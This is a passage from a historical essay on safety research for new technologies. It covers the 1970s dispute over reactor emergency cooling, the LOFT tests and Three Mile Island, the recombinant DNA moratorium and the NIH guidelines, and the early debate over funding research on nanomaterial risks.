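Morris Rosen headed the AEC branch that assessed how reactor systems performed. In one memo, written less than a month before the interim criteria appeared, he and his deputy, Robert Colmar, warned that the computer programs could not provide a clear basis for licensing. Rosen testified that safety margins once thought to exist did not exist, while reactors kept getting more powerful. Colmar wanted reactors to run at lower power until there was more experimental evidence, and called the criteria "a triumph of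 hope over reason". By then the AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar had asked for a transfer.

Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that had drafted the criteria, also declined to support them fully. He explained that if one variable in the calculations were 20 percent lower, emergency cooling that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the measurements could easily be off by that much. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben about the safety margin but admitted that Lauben understood this part of the problem better than he did.

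Philip Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had cancelled, submitted cautious written testimony. Under questioning he was much more critical and said that many colleagues shared his doubts. Asked to back this up, he read out a list of 28 names, including Cottrell's. Cottrell had written to the AEC in December 1971 that his staff were not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of his superiors had then asked for the letter back, saying it was only a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not.

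Curtis Haire managed safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's contractor in Idaho. In April he testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication and had forced Aerojet to remove almost everything about what the failed model tests might mean for real emergency cooling. The next day Shaw accepted the word "censoring", but said that reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Haire returned to the stand, called the practice "an inhibition of free and open discussion", and said it was meant to spare Shaw's division questions from the public. He later lost his post as manager of the safety programme, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

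Shaw insisted that the criteria were adequate and that no important experimental data were missing. Ford then asked him which documents he had used for his written testimony, and Shaw could not name one. He also could not identify the main experiments on how rods cool when water returns to the core. When Ford named the programme, Shaw said he thought he had started it. The trade press treated this as a humiliation, but Shaw's poor memory under questioning is weak evidence of whether emergency cooling worked. The doubts of Rosen, Lauben and Rittenhouse are better evidence, because all three knew the calculations or the experiments at first hand and risked their careers by criticising them.

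Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, raised a broader objection in a letter to James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor at the AEC. He had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially if nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments. Such experiments would be expensive, he wrote, but the government had already paid for full-scale tests of nuclear weapons. He also complained that the AEC had not properly involved its own laboratories in preparing the criteria.

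### The case for licensing without the tests

The dissenting witnesses mostly complained that nobody knew enough, and their evidence did not show that emergency cooling would fail. The AEC had a reasonable reply, which Walker thinks the public dispute obscured. The accident was improbable, since a very large pipe would have to break completely. The criteria also included pessimistic assumptions, such as every fuel rod becoming equally hot. Some experiments, including tests of core sprays, had matched the predictions, and emergency cooling systems had improved greatly since 1966.

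Delay would also have been expensive. A full testing programme would have taken years, and each month that a finished reactor stood idle cost its owner millions of dollars. The AEC had more than 50 applications under review in 1971, and several parts of the country were short of generating capacity.

These arguments were stronger against a long shutdown than against Colmar's proposal to run reactors at lower power, which would have widened the safety margin without closing the plants. The claim that the criteria were conservative also rested partly on the disputed computer programs. Seaborg told President Nixon in 1971 that the chance of an accident was so small that it was hard to estimate. Even if he was right, a probability that is hard to estimate is a weak basis for deciding how much research to do.

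In the autumn of 1972, before the hearings had finished, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the emergency cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearings to get the issue out of the way while the reactors came into service. The reactors operating, under construction or on order that year had a capacity of about 127 million kilowatts, equal to roughly 40 percent of the country's generating capacity in 1970. New research could still lead to better equipment, but with so much already built or ordered, stopping the programme because of a bad result would have been very costly.

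### The cooling rule, a new agency and LOFT at last

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, became chairman of the AEC in 1973. That May, she transferred responsibility for conventional reactor safety research from Shaw to Herbert Kouts, another former chairman of the advisory committee. Shaw resigned within weeks. *Seventies* credits the change with a huge increase in research, particularly on emergency cooling.

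On 28 December 1973 the commissioners issued a final cooling rule, which was slightly stricter than the interim criteria and filled some of their gaps. Most manufacturers had wanted weaker limits. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic because the experiments were still missing. The rule required a cautious method of calculation, which gave later researchers clear predictions to compare with real tests.

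In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reactor development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The dispute over emergency cooling helped bring this about, though the AEC had also been fighting critics over radiation limits and the hot water that power stations discharge into rivers. The law also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators who wanted an experiment no longer had to persuade the division developing the next reactor.

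Physicists outside the government were less alarmed than the Union. In 1975 a committee of the American Physical Society published a year-long study of water-cooled reactors. According to the FAS Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), the committee found no reason for substantial short-term concern about accidents, but it wanted a major continuing effort to make reactors safer and to limit the damage from any accident.

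LOFT finally began tests without nuclear heat in 1976. In its first nuclear test, on 9 December 1978, operators opened valves to simulate a complete break in a main inlet pipe and let the emergency system respond. They repeated the test at higher power the following May. The table gives the results from Leach and Linebarger's *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (1979), with temperatures converted to Celsius.

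| | December 1978 | May 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 24.9 megawatts | 36.7 megawatts |
| Highest cladding temperature | 516°C | 641°C |
| Time of highest temperature | 5.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Cladding wet again throughout the core | 8.0 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| First emergency water injected | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Core full of water again | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |

The cladding stayed far below the 1,260°C limit in the interim criteria. It first cooled before any emergency water entered the system. As hotter water reached the break, the outflow dropped sharply. The pumps were still running, so for a couple of seconds more water entered the reactor vessel than left it, and the surplus swept through the core.

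The computer programs had predicted the first rise in temperature but missed this early cooling. After the first test, the analysts adjusted their model until it reproduced the cooling, but the model then failed to predict the same effect in the second test. In 1970 the programs had also missed a failure of emergency cooling in the small model. Although the effect they missed this time made the reactor safer, both errors justified Weinberg's distrust of untested calculations.

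Leach and Linebarger calculated that a large commercial reactor would probably behave the same way. The OECD LOFT Project was more cautious and thought the early cooling would probably matter much less in a full-size core. In June 1982 engineers ran another large-break test, with the pumps set up to prevent the early cooling. The cladding reached 804°C, hotter than before but still well within the limit.

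The AEC had been right that its criteria were conservative for large pipe breaks, and the failure that the Union had called probable did not occur in LOFT. But the AEC did not know this when it licensed the reactors. The evidence came five years after the final rule, from a reactor with about one-fiftieth the power of a commercial one.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, between LOFT's first two nuclear tests, a much smaller leak destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that kept the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and water escaped through it. The emergency cooling started automatically, but a gauge on the tank showed a high water level, so the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the cooling. Much of the core then melted, although the containment held and very little radioactivity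 escaped.

LOFT's managers quickly changed their plans. On 31 May they opened a similar valve on their own reactor, with almost no heat in the core and no emergency cooling. The water level in the pressuriser fell for 48 seconds. Then water began to boil elsewhere in the system, and the pressuriser refilled. Its gauge read full after 73 seconds and stayed there until nearly 24 minutes into the test, although steam was collecting in one of the main pipes. The gauge also read too high because it did not correct for the water's temperature. Operators who relied on it would have been badly misled about how much water covered the core.

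This test took place nine weeks after the accident and needed only minor changes to the instruments, so money and construction delays do not fully explain why nobody had done it earlier. Researchers had concentrated on the largest pipe break because they thought that emergency cooling that could handle it would also handle smaller ones. But a small leak develops slowly, which gives people time to make things worse. Leach and Linebarger found that none of the computer programs accurately predicted the later pressure in the small-leak test, partly because nobody knew how the valve behaved when water passed through it. Rockwell's complaint about unrealistic accidents therefore seems much more reasonable, though he made it on behalf of an industry that wanted less safety research.

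In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015), a chemist who had worked in a reactor division that closed in the late 1960s, blames Shaw's cuts and argues that continued research on loss of coolant might have produced improvements in time to prevent the accident. This is possible. If Phillips had kept to its schedule, LOFT would have finished its planned tests in 1972, and researchers would have had more than six years to study smaller leaks. But the planned tests were about large breaks, so extra money would have helped only if someone had also redirected the research to smaller leaks.

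About 18 months before the accident, a similar reactor had failed in much the same way while running at low power. Bert Dunn, a manager at the company that had designed both reactors, wrote a memo warning that a wrong response from operators could lead to a serious accident and advising what they should do. *Seventies* reports that the memo never reached the people who ran the plants. Seven years earlier, Haire had described how Shaw's office kept safety findings from circulating. This time the communication failure was inside a company, and more experiments by the new research office could not have corrected it.

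The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island wanted risk studies to focus on small leaks, multiple failures and human error. The NRC devoted another 25 LOFT tests to small leaks and other combinations of faults. It also made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are. The AEC had commissioned a pioneering study of this kind before it was abolished, but the NRC had withdrawn its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident.

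### Paying for LOFT

By 1980 LOFT cost about $50 million a year to run, regardless of how many tests it carried out. That was more than twice what the AEC spent annually on all water-cooled reactor safety between 1968 and 1971, though inflation accounts for much of the difference. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had been asking for this kind of research since 1966, recommended closing the reactor within two years unless someone else would pay for it. Researchers had answered the large-break question fairly well by then, so the recommendation was not necessarily a retreat from safety.

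The US Department of Energy turned to other governments. Ten countries eventually joined a project under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with a budget of $91 million for eight tests. In the last test, in July 1985, researchers deliberately damaged the fuel to measure how much radioactive material it released and where the material went. This brought LOFT back towards the 1962 question of what happens when a core overheats and the emergency cooling fails to protect it.

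The OECD LOFT Project had hoped sharing the cost would keep other large test facilities open. By the time it published its history in 1990, many had closed for lack of money and nobody was replacing them, although specialists everywhere agreed that such facilities were essential.

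## Recombinant DNA: from the 1974 moratorium to relaxed rules

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors years before anyone tested emergency cooling on a running one. In 1974, by contrast, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, including some of their own, until someone knew more about the hazards. The pause lasted about seven months. Strict rules followed, and by 1982 the US government had loosened or removed most of them.

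### Joining DNA from different organisms

Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher takes a plasmid out of a bacterium and cuts it open with an enzyme. The same enzyme cuts up DNA from another organism, leaving ends that stick to the cut plasmid. The researcher puts the joined loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. A flask of bacteria can then supply enough of one gene to study, or make the protein the gene codes for. Talbot, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own. By 1983, when he wrote, bacteria were producing human insulin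 and growth hormone.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in human intestines and trades genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists worried that a foreign gene might make the bacterium produce a poison or help it spread to new places. They worried most about viruses that cause tumours. One of these, the monkey virus SV40, causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated early polio vaccine that millions of people received in the 1950s, apparently without harming them.

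In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join SV40 DNA to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, relates that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson had directed NIH and issued its rules, so he was writing partly about his own work.

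Berg also arranged a January 1973 meeting where about 100 scientists reviewed the viruses that laboratories were handling. They found no evidence that any of these viruses had caused cancer in people, but this did not show what the viruses' DNA might do inside a gut bacterium.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference (one of a series of informal scientific meetings) in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described how an enzyme had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers in the audience asked for a discussion of the risks. On the last morning, the remaining attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine.

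The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines" if these seemed necessary. They did not ask for a pause or research money. In one version, Singer and Soll (1973) called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous", but in the published letter they wrote, more cautiously, that some might prove hazardous.

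The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, whose 11 members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in July 1974. Their moratorium applied to two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but the committee asked them to weigh such plans carefully.

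Berg and the others wanted an advisory committee at NIH to develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules, oversee experiments on their hazards, and write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that there was little experimental data.

The signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique together. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, went further than the committee asked. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions, and he promised to stop his own ongoing experiments of the first type. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody policed the voluntary pause, but the field was small and researchers talked constantly,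 so a violation would have been hard to hide.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting that the committee had wanted took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the final list of participants, and about 150 people came. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended.

Few of the biologists knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked members of the panel that had drafted rules for plasmids to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, then called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's categories of restriction.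 Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, disagreed with the rest of his panel on animal viruses, who thought that existing safety rules for cancer viruses would be enough in most cases. In a minority report that only he signed, Lewis said that work with animal virus DNA should wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, the panel agreed to require both physical and biological containment when scientists put viral DNA into bacteria.

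On the third evening, lawyers explained negligence and workers' compensation to the scientists, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach their own agreement. The organisers spent the night drafting one. At noon the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

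The final version is Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They recommended that most of the work resume, with containment as strong as the estimated risk required. Standards would be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. Three kinds of work would have to wait:

- copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens
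- copying DNA that contained toxin genes
- growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products

Berg and colleagues also gave "high priority" to research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders their survival. They wanted ways to detect escapes too. They considered it particularly important to have some of this information before anyone used the technique on a large scale, which comes close to a milestone condition. But they did not say how much money the research needed or who should provide it. They also saw that money alone would not be enough, because the people making recombinant DNA did not usually study infection or ecology, and researchers from those fields would have to be brought in.

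### Matching containment to risk

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules. It then worked on detailed guidelines for more than a year, and Fredrickson issued them on 23 June 1976. The National Institutes of Health (1976) acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

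The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One of them, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice, as in a hospital laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for work that might put droplets into the air. P3 laboratories had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed inwards. In P4 laboratories, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

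Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that would do badly outside the laboratory. It had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 combined K-12, a standard strain kept in laboratories since the 1920s, with plasmids or viruses that did not spread easily. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain, plasmid or virus and show in laboratory tests that no more than about one in 100 million cells would preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. EK3 required the same result in animals, including humans or other primates.

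The level depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The examples below come from Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). All except the virus examples apply to "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts unknown pieces.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
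| Plants that make no toxins and carry no disease | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA required some of the strictest containment because it might contain genes that would act in humans, or hidden viruses that could infect them. The rules gave scientists a practical reason to study the DNA they were handling, since knowing more about it could allow them to use less containment. For example, if a piece of bird DNA was 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes, the researcher could drop one level, either to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1.

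The guidelines banned some experiments, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin or deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA. For the rest, the National Institutes of Health admitted that the scale depended on informed guesswork. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) said that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists" and that any chance of severe injury, however low, had to count as an environmental impact.

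At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Companies therefore complied voluntarily, except where a state or town made the rules compulsory. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra restrictions.

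NIH was now both funding the research and policing it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed reactors. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that the arrangement worked reasonably well. NIH and the National Science Foundation provided most of the research funding, so scientists feared losing it, and the committee met in public. When Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission in 1980, NIH penalised his current grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

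### A bacterium that could not live outside

Under these rules, NIH-funded researchers could not do shotgun experiments on mouse or frog DNA in *E. coli* until an EK2 system existed. At Asilomar, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner had led a session on disabling bacteria and their carriers, and one group stayed up that night to design a safer virus carrier on paper. Participants left the meeting expecting suitable strains "in the near future".

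Curtiss set out to build the bacterium. His strain, χ1776, had mutations that prevented it from making materials for its cell wall. In the laboratory, researchers supplied the missing nutrient, which is too scarce in nature to keep the cells alive. Talbot lists other weaknesses that designers could add to such strains, including sensitivity to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut. By January 1977, almost two years after Asilomar, NIH had certified χ1776 for use with two plasmids and had also certified one weakened virus carrier.

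Curtiss's safety research directly produced a tool that allowed other people's experiments to start. According to Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, the mutations also made the cells fragile, which helped researchers break them open to recover the recombinant DNA.

Even with the strain, work on primate DNA in January 1977 still needed one of the very few P4 laboratories, because no EK3 system existed. Tests in a flask cannot reproduce every condition in a human gut, so the guidelines kept EK3 as a separate level.

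### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977, NIH's advisers got help from specialists of a kind largely absent from Asilomar, who met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could make the bacterial strain K-12 cause disease. The specialists concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen.

The reasoning depended on traits that K-12 had lost. The University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* lists several defects, including a damaged outer layer that affects how well the cells attach to the gut wall and a missing coating that they also need for attachment. A single foreign gene is very unlikely to repair all of these defects.

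Much of this argument was available before Asilomar. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence there that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Fredrickson notes that the plasmid panel had made similar calculations, which participants had no time to absorb. If Berg's organisers had invited more specialists in infectious disease, they might have reached part of the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier, at almost no cost. It is less clear that the divided participants would have believed it in 1975.

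The conclusion covered only one strain of one species. K-12 does not settle in a normal bowel, but it can survive passing through, so plasmids might still move into the bacteria that live there. Singer reported that for certain plasmids such transfers were usually too rare to detect in the laboratory. The Falmouth meeting also did not settle questions about animal viruses and plant diseases, and NIH took part in separate meetings on those.

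### Feeding a tumour virus to mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, ran the best-known experiments on the hazards. They tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Rowe also sat on the committee that had written the guidelines.

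The team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. It then tested the mice for antibodies, which would show that the virus had escaped from the bacteria and multiplied. The guidelines classed this kind of work as risky enough to require a P4 laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reported that NIH planned to run such "worst case" experiments in a sealed trailer behind a barbed-wire fence.

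Live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice. The researchers did infect some mice by injecting a bacterial virus that carried two copies of polyoma DNA joined end to end, presumably because a complete viral loop can free itself from a double copy. This material was still far less infectious than polyoma itself. Moving the viral DNA into bacteria seemed to make it safer to handle, at least for this virus.

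John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) had made this argument to NIH in December 1977, before the results were out. In an account published by EMBO, he calls the NIH approach to viruses "just madness". He argued that because viruses have evolved to infect, the most dangerous way to study one is to work with the whole virus, and the safest is to put a piece of its DNA in a bacterial plasmid. NIH responded by suggesting a joint workshop, held at Ascot, England, in early 1978.

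The historian Susan Wright thinks the planners designed the polyoma experiments to reassure people. According to Grist, she found a transcript of a planning meeting at which someone said that using known pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another participant called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The planners chose weakened bacteria. Grist adds that some test animals still developed tumours and that these results never appeared in a major journal. However, the team published its work on both mice and hamsters in *Science* in 1979.

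The transcript undermines any claim that this was a worst-case test. A tougher host might have survived longer in the animals and given the viral DNA more chances to escape. But the guidelines already required weakened hosts for most work with viral DNA, so the experiment tested roughly what scientists were going to do. It could not show whether a bacterium might itself make a harmful protein from a foreign gene, which was a separate worry, because polyoma could do damage only after getting out of the bacteria. If NIH told a press conference in 1979 that this form of research was "perfectly safe", as Grist reports, it claimed too much.

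### Who paid for the hazard research

Berg's committee had named no sum, so nobody could hold NIH to one. Ordinary grants and laboratory budgets paid for much of the early hazard research. Curtiss's patent acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation and two NIH institutes.

The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) cites unpublished NIH figures showing that on 1 January 1977 researchers at Harvard held $528,627 in grants for recombinant DNA work, and biochemists at Stanford held $1,439,676. Together they held nearly $2 million when thousands of laboratories had yet to take up the technique. No equally clear total exists for research into the technique's hazards in those years, so its share of the field's money is uncertain.

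Later totals also have problems. In *Biotechnology* (1986), GAO, the congressional audit office, counted federal spending on biotechnology and on its risks for fiscal year 1985. It found that each of the five agencies it examined defined biotechnology differently, so a percentage based on those definitions would not mean much.

The timing of NIH's actions suggests that it gave risk assessment a lower priority than Berg's committee had. In July 1974, the committee put hazard experiments first among the new advisory group's jobs. NIH had guidelines two years later, but it did not propose a formal plan for assessing the risks until April 1979, after it had already relaxed the rules.

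### Relaxing the rules

The advisory committee drafted its first revisions in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop, and NIH published proposals that September. The revised guidelines took effect in December 1978. They lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also expanded the committee from 16 members to 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public health or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the local community.

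The revision also let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposed change at least 30 days before a committee meeting, and the committee would vote after hearing comments. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more types of experiment, lowered containment levels again and dropped many requirements for advance approval. It had also let companies exceed the 10-litre limit to make insulin and other products, after the committee studied each proposal.

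Some people who had called for caution now thought the rules were changing too slowly. By early 1979 Singer was complaining that the committee was starting to look like a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. NIH kept the committee and went on loosening the rules.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to safety research. Talbot credits the risk experiments with part of the scientific support for the changes. Falmouth probably mattered most, because it came while the first revision was under discussion and dealt with the strain that most people were using. The polyoma papers came out after the main revision, so they can only have influenced later ones. Ordinary experience also mattered, since by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories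 with no demonstrated harm. But researchers did much of that work under the rules, so it does not show what would have happened without them.

### Was the alarm a mistake?

Watson came to believe that a few scientists had frightened the public about a danger for which they had no evidence, and had then spent years working under rules that protected nobody. Later findings mostly support his view. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that a 1981 assessment for Congress had found the early fears of creating dangerous microbes and letting them escape generally ill-founded, though the assessment did not call the techniques completely free of risk. The rules also made the fears harder to test because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they restricted as hazardous were the ones that could have measured the hazard.

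Berg defended the decision when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him about it on television in 1977. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* Walters agrees, because in 1973 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He puts the total delay to the field at two or three years at most, and blames much of it on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision. This judgement seems fairer than Watson's. His case against the 1978 rules is strong, because the Falmouth conclusion was a year old by then, but his case against the pause is much weaker, because it lasted only seven months and was ended by the scientists who had called for it.

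Other critics thought the scientists' concerns were too narrow. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff mocked Asilomar as the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". He and Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, objected to how the organisers had defined the problem. The Asilomar debate was largely about whether a microbe might accidentally escape from a laboratory and make someone ill. Sinsheimer asked whether people should move genes between bacteria and higher organisms at all, when evolution had kept the two largely apart, and whether any laboratory test could reveal the long-term effects.

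A group of biologists from the activist organisation Science for the People sent an open letter to Asilomar. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The group later argued in Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* that the technology's ultimate uses were probably the gravest threat. It feared that governments would offer genetic fixes to people whose real problem was their working conditions or the lack of social services.

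The great advantage of the narrow question about accidents was that experiments could answer it. NIH could not have learned from mouse studies whether people should redesign living things. But Sinsheimer and Chargaff were right that a good answer about accidents would leave their own questions open, and some of these came back as the technology spread. The 1976 guidelines banned deliberate release. A later National Academies account found that the alleged laboratory hazards had not materialised, but still listed the release of new organisms as an unsettled risk.

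In February 2025, scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The programme included biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had left out, and organisms meant to live outside conventional containment, which now include those with gene drives.

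## Nanomaterials and the demand for 10 percent of the research budget

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did not say how much should be spent on the hazard research they wanted, but calls for research on nanomaterials eventually did. In April 2008 the physicist Andrew Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money for work on the risks. By then officials and their critics disagreed about how much the government was already spending on this work. Their figures for 2006 ranged from $13 million to $68 million, though the lowest and highest both came from the same list of 246 projects.

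### Why size and shape matter

Engineered nanomaterials have at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Dividing a material this finely greatly increases its surface area. Cutting a cube with one-centimetre edges into cubes with 10-nanometre edges would increase the total surface area a million times, from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres, without changing the mass. Solids react at their surfaces, so a gram of very fine powder can react much faster than a gram of coarse powder. Even gold, which is normally inert, becomes highly reactive at this scale, according to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008).

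Very small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. Maynard (2008) told Congress in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* that nanometre-sized particles can move along nerve cells and make proteins misfold, which might lead to disease.

He explained the importance of shape with a knife and a skillet. Both are mostly iron, but they cause different injuries and need different safety rules. People can see why, but a jar of nanometre-sized titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder. American regulators judged chemicals mainly by their composition, so they could easily miss such differences. But an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2008 that most of the 35 new nanomaterials that companies had reported since 2005 behaved like their ordinary forms.

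Carbon nanotubes caused particular concern. They are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tubes, often thousands of times thinner than a hair, and some are long enough to resemble asbestos fibres. Long asbestos fibres are dangerous because they last for years in the body and the cells that clean the lungs cannot swallow them whole. The graphite in a pencil is also carbon, so researchers cannot tell from the chemical formula alone whether nanotubes pose a similar danger.

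### From a research centre to a percentage

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report that the British government had commissioned. They recommended a dedicated centre to study how manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes affect people and the environment. They also advised factories and laboratories to treat these materials as hazardous, and to avoid releasing them, until more was known. The government declined to fund the centre.

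In the United States, companies joined the campaign. *Team of 15 companies and NGOs call for nanosafety funding* (Christine, 2006) reproduces a letter that 15 organisations sent to members of the congressional spending committees. DuPont, BASF and other chemical companies signed it alongside Environmental Defense and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the Atomic Energy Commission over emergency cooling. The signatories pointed out that research on health and environmental risks received $38.5 million, less than 4 percent of the nanotechnology budget, and asked for a significant increase without specifying an amount.

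The companies had practical reasons for signing. Federal research would give them methods for testing their own materials, and the public tended to distrust research that industry paid for. Maynard described an "information trap" in which companies knew enough to doubt a material's safety but not enough to plan a response. The companies were asking taxpayers to fund work that would help them sell their products, so their signatures are weaker evidence of alarm than they might appear.

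Later in 2006 Maynard and 13 co-authors published *Safe handling of nanotechnology* in *Nature*. They set deadlines for five tasks, including 3 to 10 years to develop instruments for measuring exposure in air and water, and 5 to 15 years to develop reliable toxicity tests. They wanted governments to have research programmes in place within 12 months to support this work.

Maynard had already been asking for $50 million a year for targeted research, a figure based on an assessment of the most urgent questions. In testimony in April 2008, he asked for at least 10 percent of the total research budget, to cover both this work and exploratory research to anticipate problems with newer materials. The budget was about $1.5 billion, so the exploratory research would need roughly another $100 million. He gave no comparable calculation for this second sum, so the 10 percent was less well founded than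 the $50 million. P. Lee Ferguson, a chemist at the University of South Carolina, gave the same minimum, telling a Senate committee that measuring nanomaterials, testing their toxicity and assessing exposure would take at least a tenth of the budget.

### Counting the projects

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government launched in 2000, coordinates research at many agencies. In February 2008 it published a strategy for safety research that included the list of 246 projects. *Statement of Ambassador Richard M. Russell* (Russell, 2008), a White House science official's testimony to the Senate, called the projects a $68 million investment.

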